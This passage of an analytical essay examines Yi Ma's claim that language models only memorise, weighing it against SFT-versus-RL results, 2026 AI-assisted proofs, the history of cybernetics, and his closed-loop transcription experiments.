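Ma also uses "memorising" in an unusually broad sense. He applies it to any system that has learned the distribution of its data, meaning which texts or images are likely, and can generate new examples from it. A model that writes an original sonnet would still count as memorising. He thinks language models do no more than this because language is already a compressed record of what people learned through their senses. The model compresses this record again, treating it as a raw signal, and Ma sees nothing in the mechanism that requires understanding.

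The show notes have the heading "LLMs Don't Understand—They Memorize", but Ma was less certain in the interview. He said he didn't know whether a model that solves logical problems has mastered logic or only emulates people who have. He compared the question to P versus NP, where most researchers suspect a difference but nobody has proved one. The textbook also lists the difference between memorising and understanding as an open question.

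Experiments on smaller models have had mixed results. Researchers trained a transformer network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Another network learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map of the city contained impossible routes.

Elsewhere, the same chapter claims more firmly that existing models "only learn data distributions" and reason inductively. Someone who notices that 3 + 5, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11 are all even might conclude by induction that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Deduction proves it, since (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). Ma thinks models do a statistical form of induction, estimating what is likely to come next from the input they are given.

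I don't think that description is enough to support the argument. One could also describe a perfect logician as a system that gives all its probability to valid next steps. The description covers only the system's output, and the question is what procedure produces it. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network and found that it had learned a general procedure for addition.

### Cards and street directions

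Ma has helped to test a narrower version of the question, as last-named author on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares two ways to train an already trained model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce correct answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

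They used Llama-3.2-Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters, and two tasks:

- **Cards.** The model sees four playing cards and must combine their numbers into an equation that equals 24. It trained with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, and the test made them worth 11, 12 and 13.
- **Directions.** The model follows instructions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north", and the test required relative ones such as "left".

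Each task had a text version and an image version. The scores below are for the new rule. They show the percentage of puzzles solved for cards and the percentage of correct steps for directions.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

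Reinforcement learning helped and supervised training hurt in all four cases. The gains on cards were small, however, and the model still failed at least 85% of those puzzles. Chu and colleagues still needed some supervised training first, to get the model to answer in a consistent format.

The title claims a little more than the experiment shows. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but they measured failure under a new rule. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% could mean mainly that the model kept answering "north" when only "left" and "right" were allowed, which is different from reproducing routes from its training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised training data, so the choice of examples may matter as well as the method.

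Still, the result counts against any general claim that models only memorise. Companies now train their leading models extensively with rewards, and by the standard of Ma's own paper, such training can produce rules that transfer. Such training also weakens the claim that models only learn the distribution of their data, because a reward can make an answer more likely even if people rarely wrote it.

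### The mathematics of 2026

Ma gave the interview in December 2025. Ten months later, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes the result, which OpenAI released with a computer-checked proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an Anthropic model, with no human input, found the core algorithm for a separate refutation.

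This is hard to explain as memorising in the ordinary sense. Most experts believed the hypothesis, and many papers assumed it. If the model had only reproduced what its training text made likely, it would have repeated that the hypothesis was true.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). According to 虎嗅网's *丘成桐等数学家发声当晚，AI证明黎曼猜想获得了独立验证* (2026), they checked that the code expresses the hypothesis correctly and compiles, that nobody had altered a definition to make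 the task easier, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. In an interview with 韩 (2026), in *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？*, Yau called the proof a great contribution but said that people had already thought of all its methods, which the AI had combined to take a big step forward. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told 龙 and other reporters that the AI had done only the last small part of a long effort. Xu Wenqiang, a mathematician at Tsinghua University, said that AI had not yet produced an idea as original as Riemann's use of complex analysis to study the primes.

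These remarks suggest how Ma could defend a weaker claim. In his textbook, he asks whether a machine can create new mathematical concepts, and combining existing methods doesn't show that it can. But the standard has become very high, since most human mathematicians also spend their careers combining known methods, and nobody says they have only memorised mathematics.

Another possible defence is that nobody yet understands the proof. It would run to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and *有人欢呼历史性成就，有人担忧数学将终结，“AI破解黎曼猜想”引发震动* (于 and 甄, 2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't fully understand it either. But that is a fact about the readers, and it isn't true of every AI proof. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement in October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

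### Scale with feedback

Ma's best reply may be that these systems no longer rely on scale alone. Developers also train them on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as writing programs and proofs. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the checker rejects invalid steps and the model can try again. In 2022, Ma and his co-authors described reinforcement learning as a closed loop because the results of a system's actions correct its later ones. If this kind of feedback made large models good at mathematics, their success supports his view that feedback matters.

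The checker's feedback builds on scale rather than replacing it. The checker guarantees that a finished proof is valid, but it cannot find one. If each of 100 steps has 20 plausible choices, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible arguments, far too many to try. The model has to propose good steps often enough for the search to succeed, and it learns to do this mostly from training on an enormous amount of text.

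The textbook answers this too, saying that improving current models still depends largely on people, who supervise them, evaluate them and select the best, a process it calls "artificial selection". That is partly true of mathematics, where people wrote the checker and usually choose the problems. But no person has to mark each attempt, so the loop can run millions of times.

Few other subjects have anything like Lean. Transformer notes that models still struggle with open-ended situations where no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action to reward. Ma's objection is more plausible there, since more computation alone cannot provide the missing test of whether an answer is correct.

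## What Ma takes from Wiener, Shannon and Turing, and the research he wants

Ma wants a learning system to check its own predictions against what it observes. He takes this idea from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. He takes a way to measure what the system has learned from Shannon, and the requirement that a machine be able to compute it from Turing.

### Feedback and games from Wiener

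A heater on a timer is an open-loop system, because it runs for the same time however warm the room is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and correcting the difference from the target. *An Informal Introduction to Intelligence*, a later version of the first chapter of Ma's textbook, gives the general equations, and a simple case shows how they work. Suppose an error grows by 20% at every step:

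xₙ₊₁ = 1.2xₙ

If an error follows the rule xₙ₊₁ = 1.2xₙ, it is about six times as large after ten steps. If a controller measures each error and applies a correction of −0.7xₙ, the rule becomes xₙ₊₁ = 0.5xₙ, and about a thousandth of the original error is left after ten steps.

Ma and colleagues object that researchers usually train classifiers and image generators separately, as open-loop systems that cannot correct their own mistakes. They call closed-loop systems "inherently more stable and adaptive" and cite Wiener, but Wiener was more careful. Feedback makes a system more stable only if the corrections are the right size. Suppose an error xₙ grows by 20% at each step when left alone. A correction of −2.5xₙ gives xₙ₊₁ = 1.2xₙ − 2.5xₙ = −1.3xₙ, so the error changes sign and still grows at every step. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* describes patients with an injured cerebellum who reach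 for a pencil, overshoot and begin to swing uncontrollably.

Ma's use of games also comes from Wiener, who added a chapter on machines that learn by playing games to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. Wiener's games were mostly against an opponent or the outside world. Ma moves the game inside the system, where one network looks for errors in what another produces.

### Bits from Shannon, computability from Turing

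Shannon's 1948 theory measures information in bits, and the coding rate comes from its treatment of imperfect copies. For a single Gaussian number with variance σ², the fewest bits that keep the average squared error within ε² are ½ log₂(σ²/ε²), or zero if ε² is at least σ². Ma's group uses ½ log₂(1 + σ²/ε²). *Pursuit of a Discriminative Representation for Multiple Subspaces via Sequential Games* (Pai, Psenka and colleagues, 2022) derives this version by adding a little noise to the signal before encoding it. When σ² is 100 times ε², the two formulas differ by less than 0.01 bits. When σ² equals ε², Shannon's formula gives zero bits and Ma's gives half a bit. Ma's formula is least accurate when the permitted error is large, which is the case his derivation of the transformer relies on.

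Ma doesn't want the shortest possible description of the data, because it would have no useful organisation and finding it is usually impractical.

In 1936 Turing defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can produce by following fixed rules. *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence* places this idea in a sequence that runs from incomputable to computable, tractable, scalable and finally "natural", which means achievable with the limited resources of a living creature. Complexity theorists developed the modern idea of tractability mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. The length of the shortest program that outputs a dataset is incomputable. Turing's definition excludes this length but allows a calculation that would outlast the universe, so Ma's standard is much stricter than Turing's.

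### How accurate the history is

*An Informal Introduction* presents neural networks, information theory, game theory and computing as products of one effort to imitate natural intelligence, with Wiener at its centre. The dates don't support this account. Turing's 1936 paper came twelve years before Wiener's *Cybernetics* and answered a question in mathematical logic. John von Neumann proved the central theorem of two-player games in 1928. The textbook describes the artificial neuron of 1943 as inspired by Wiener's programme, but McCulloch and Pitts, who proposed it, cited only three works, all on logic and none by Wiener.

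Wiener was influential before *Cybernetics* appeared. He had published on feedback and purpose in 1943, and Pitts went to work with him that year. Shannon acknowledged a heavy debt to Wiener's wartime research on prediction. The textbook also credits Shannon's theory to Wiener's insight that information is neither matter nor energy, but Shannon had worked on the theory for years and began publishing it in July 1948, a few months before *Cybernetics* came out.

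Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) starts from Wiener's and Shannon's nearly identical mathematics of information in 1948 and follows the competing developments afterwards, according to the British Society for Literature and Science's review, *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment*. Issues in Science and Technology's review, *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, adds that information theory drifted away from cybernetics and outlasted it, and that the legacy of cybernetics isn't tied to any particular equations. Ma's attempt to give Wiener's ideas a formula addresses a weakness in the original programme.

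Shannon might have had doubts about how far Ma takes that formula. In a 1956 note, "The Bandwagon", he warned that information theory had become a fashion. He expected it to help other fields, but only after slow work on hypotheses and experiments. Ma's image experiments are work of that kind, but he goes well beyond them when he suggests that compressive closed loops may be the "universal learning engine" behind all intelligent behaviour, from DNA to the brain. He and his co-authors call that part of their argument speculative.

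Turing is even harder to cite against trial and error. In his 1950 paper, he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He compared its structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could think of a change to fix it. Engineers improved neural networks in much the same way. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what happened inside the machine, so he was prepared to accept a black box. Wiener, not Turing, contrasted the black box with a white box built to a definite plan.

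### Four levels of intelligence

Ma divides natural intelligence into four levels. The first two are learning by a species and learning by an individual, and he takes their names from Wiener.

| Level | Where it stores knowledge | What it stores | How it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic (species) | DNA | Genes | Reinforcement through survival |
| Ontogenetic (individual) | Brain | Memory | Feedback from errors |
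| Societal | Language | Empirical knowledge | Shared trial and error |
| Scientific | Mathematics | Scientific facts | Theories and attempts to falsify them |

The textbook dates the societal level from the emergence of *Homo sapiens* about 2.5 million years ago, but that is roughly the age of the genus *Homo*. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old.

Ma uses the levels to argue that the last decade of AI has been a "Renaissance of Cybernetics". The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. Ma classes these goals as scientific intelligence. Deep learning, in his view, has mostly reproduced abilities that people share with animals, such as recognition and prediction.

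Historical sources support a break between cybernetics and early AI. *The Birth of Cybernetics* contrasts the symbolic AI of the 1950s, which modelled thought, with the cybernetic picture of a brain connected to the world by feedback. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that he did so partly to escape association with cybernetics. Ma calls cybernetics "then-dominant", and *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution* recounts that Kline's history includes a "cybernetics craze" in the 1950s. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) comes close to Ma's conclusion in observing that AI now includes much that Wiener would have classed as cybernetics.

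But Shannon and three others wrote the Dartmouth proposal, which listed networks of neurons among its topics, and Shannon planned to apply information theory to models of the brain. Ma's comparison also works better for methods than for results. Today's systems learn by adjusting artificial neurons, as the cyberneticians hoped. But using language was the first goal on the Dartmouth list, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 solved problems once reserved for humans.

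Machines haven't reached the four levels in order, either. A model with frozen weights cannot keep learning from experience as a mouse does, yet similar models help to prove theorems. The levels are therefore more useful as a list of separate abilities than as a sequence.

### Ma's research programme

Ma and colleagues set two conditions for any new principle of intelligence. It must be interpretable, so that it reveals a measurable objective, a way to compute that objective, and the structure of what the system learns. It must also be computable at a large scale by a machine or a living thing, and scientific evidence must eventually confirm it. The second condition is strict enough to rule out many standard measures of the difference between two sets of images. But a principle that failed it could still be useful, since diffusion models work well with approximations and Ma's own derivation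 of the transformer depends on a rough one.

They also want researchers to "unite and build" instead of dividing intelligence into separate problems. Computer vision, for example, recovers a three-dimensional scene from pictures, while computer graphics draws pictures from a scene. Ma would join them, so that a system could draw the scene it has recovered and correct its model where the drawing differs from the original picture. In 2021 he organised a Berkeley course with Jitendra Malik, Shankar Sastry and Claire Tomlin that covered perception, learning and control together.

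The closing chapter of the textbook lists three shortcomings of current systems: they do not improve their own memories, their designs and training methods are inefficient, and they learn inductively from distributions of data. To address the inefficiency, Ma wants alternatives to backpropagation, which he thinks requires too many resources to occur in nature. He suggests many small encoding and decoding loops working in parallel, like the columns of the brain's cortex, each learning from local signals. For the third shortcoming, he proposes a Turing test of whether a system understands abstract concepts and a Popper test, after the philosopher Karl Popper, of whether it can form hypotheses and check them. Ma says a certified body should run the tests under a sound protocol, but he only outlines the tests and doesn't provide the protocol.

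The textbook is free online. HKU School of Computing and Data Science says the authors keep the source and version history on GitHub, where readers can discuss the book and contribute. This also fits Ma's complaint about access, since sharing a theory costs much less than sharing a cluster of graphics cards.

### Closing the loop

Ma's most developed proposal, closed-loop transcription, deals with the first shortcoming. It has two networks and works as follows:

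1. The encoder compresses images X into features Z.
2. The decoder uses Z to regenerate images X̂.
3. The encoder compresses X̂ into new features Ẑ.
4. The system compares Z with Ẑ, using rate reduction as the measure of difference.

The comparison uses features because it is hard to find a good measure of the difference between two images. Two photographs of the same cat may differ in almost every pixel. For features, the measure is

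ΔR(Z, Ẑ) = R(Z and Ẑ together) − ½[R(Z) + R(Ẑ)]

If Z and Ẑ lie on perpendicular lines, this gives 0.60 bits, as in the earlier two-class example. It falls to zero when both sets spread equally in every direction.

Training only the decoder to reduce this difference isn't enough, because the encoder may miss some of the decoder's errors. If the encoder recorded the width of objects but ignored their height, the decoder could draw every object at the wrong height without changing Ẑ. So the encoder is trained to make the difference as large as possible, which pushes it to detect the decoder's errors, while the decoder is trained to make it small. A GAN uses a separate network to detect differences, but here the encoder does so itself. The full objective also rewards the encoder for separating the classes.

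The measure still misses some errors. If a car has the feature +1 and a horse has −1, a decoder that swaps them leaves the overall spread unchanged, so ΔR is zero even though both pictures are wrong. An early version of the system made this error when it turned a car into a horse.

### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

Xili Dai and colleagues, including Ma, tested the method in *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* (2021; journal version 2022). LDR stands for linear discriminative representation, in which each class of images has its own subspace. They used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The networks and training were the same except for the objective.

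| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 24.78 | 26.06 |
| GAN with rate reduction as its objective | 20.15 | 22.16 |
| VAE-GAN, a GAN combined with an autoencoder | 33.65 | 43.25 |
| Closed loop, all images in one group | 16.43 | 19.63 |
| Closed loop, classes kept separate | 16.47 | 23.91 |

The closed loop beat the ordinary GAN on both datasets, but more than half of the improvement came from changing the GAN's objective rather than from closing the loop. Keeping the classes separate, as Ma wants, made the images worse on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues said they weren't competing for the best score. Jonathan Ho and colleagues had already reached an FID of 3.17 (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model in 2020.

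Incremental learning is a better test of Ma's claims about memory, because ordinary networks forget old classes when they train on new ones. In *Incremental Learning of Structured Memory via Closed-Loop Transcription* (2022), Tong, Dai and colleagues taught a network one class at a time. For each old class they stored only the mean and covariance of its features. While the network learned a new class, they sampled features from these statistics, passed them through the decoder and encoder, and penalised any change in their distribution.

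After learning all ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time, the network classified 59.9% of test images correctly. Its accuracy averaged 72.7% over the ten stages, against 66.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet-50, a set of 50 classes of photographs, it averaged 45.8%, against 35.2%. When the same method learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, it scored 65.5%, only 5.6 points higher, so the closed loop succeeded in retaining most of what it had learned. But it hadn't learned the classes very well, since ordinary networks that learn them all together score above 90%.

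Reviewing every class eight times closed the gap, bringing the network's accuracy to 65.8%. The review didn't require class names, but the images still arrived one class at a time, which provided much of the same information.

### The proof and later work

Pai and colleagues proved that a version of the game has the right solution in a simple case, where the labeled data lie on separate linear subspaces and both networks are linear. At the game's equilibrium, the encoder loses no information about the data, maps the classes to mutually perpendicular subspaces and recovers the same subspaces from the regenerated data. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium. They also note that one could solve this case directly by applying principal component analysis, a much older method, to each class and then making the results perpendicular.

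In experiments, the linear version worked on artificial data with three classes in 50 dimensions, even with some noise added. It only partly succeeded on MNIST, because handwritten digits lie on curved surfaces. In 2022 Ma and colleagues called the curved case an open problem.

In *Closed-Loop Transcription via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2023), Dai, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent mistakes such as turning a car into a horse by making the encoder and decoder share learned dictionaries of image patterns. The regenerated images matched the originals much more closely. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 could also reproduce animals it had never seen, such as lions and wolves. The FID improved from 46.9 to 34.5 on ImageNet but worsened from 19.6 to 28.9 on CIFAR-10. Their comparison left out the largest generative models.

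Their results also suggest that Ma was too confident about stability. The original loop trained successfully only with batches of more than 512 images, and image quality, by a standard measure, kept falling if training continued too long. The shared dictionaries fixed both problems, and batches of ten were enough. So the loop needed careful design, as one would expect from Wiener's example.

In 2025 Boyang Zheng and colleagues, including Tong, got better results with part of the idea. They trained a decoder to reverse a fixed, pretrained image encoder, then ran a diffusion model on the encoder's features. They reached an FID of 1.13 on ImageNet, with much larger networks. This supports Ma's view that well-organised features help generate images, but their method did not use a game between encoder and decoder.

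Ma's group has continued to work on the theory. The *Preface to Version 2.0* announces a new section on how learning a distribution of data relates to learning a good representation of it. In his 2026 ICML abstract, Ma mentioned ongoing work on intelligence in the "open real physical world".

### Agents that learn from feedback

Current AI agents already do part of what Ma wants, since a coding agent can run its own program and correct the errors. The textbook's first chapter originally gave robots as an example of work close to the goals of cybernetics, and the later version adds agents. In one respect, a coding agent is closer to Wiener than closed-loop transcription is, because its errors come from the outside world. In Ma's loop, the encoder produces both sets of features, so the loop misses any error the encoder cannot represent. Ma and colleagues reply that a brain has no other choice,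 since it can compare things only through its own senses. That is true, but a brain can also act and observe the result.

Agents are weaker at learning that lasts. Developers usually decide when to update a model's weights and what to reward, though an agent can save notes and read them in a later session.

Ma proposes a Wiener test of whether a system can correct itself and create new empirical knowledge, or can only be updated through outside reinforcement or supervision. An agent that runs an experiment, finds its first guess wrong and records the result for next time seems to meet much of that standard. Ma could object that the model itself has learned nothing, but he would then need to explain why the agent's notes shouldn't count, since his societal level of intelligence depends on written records that preserve knowledge outside any one brain.
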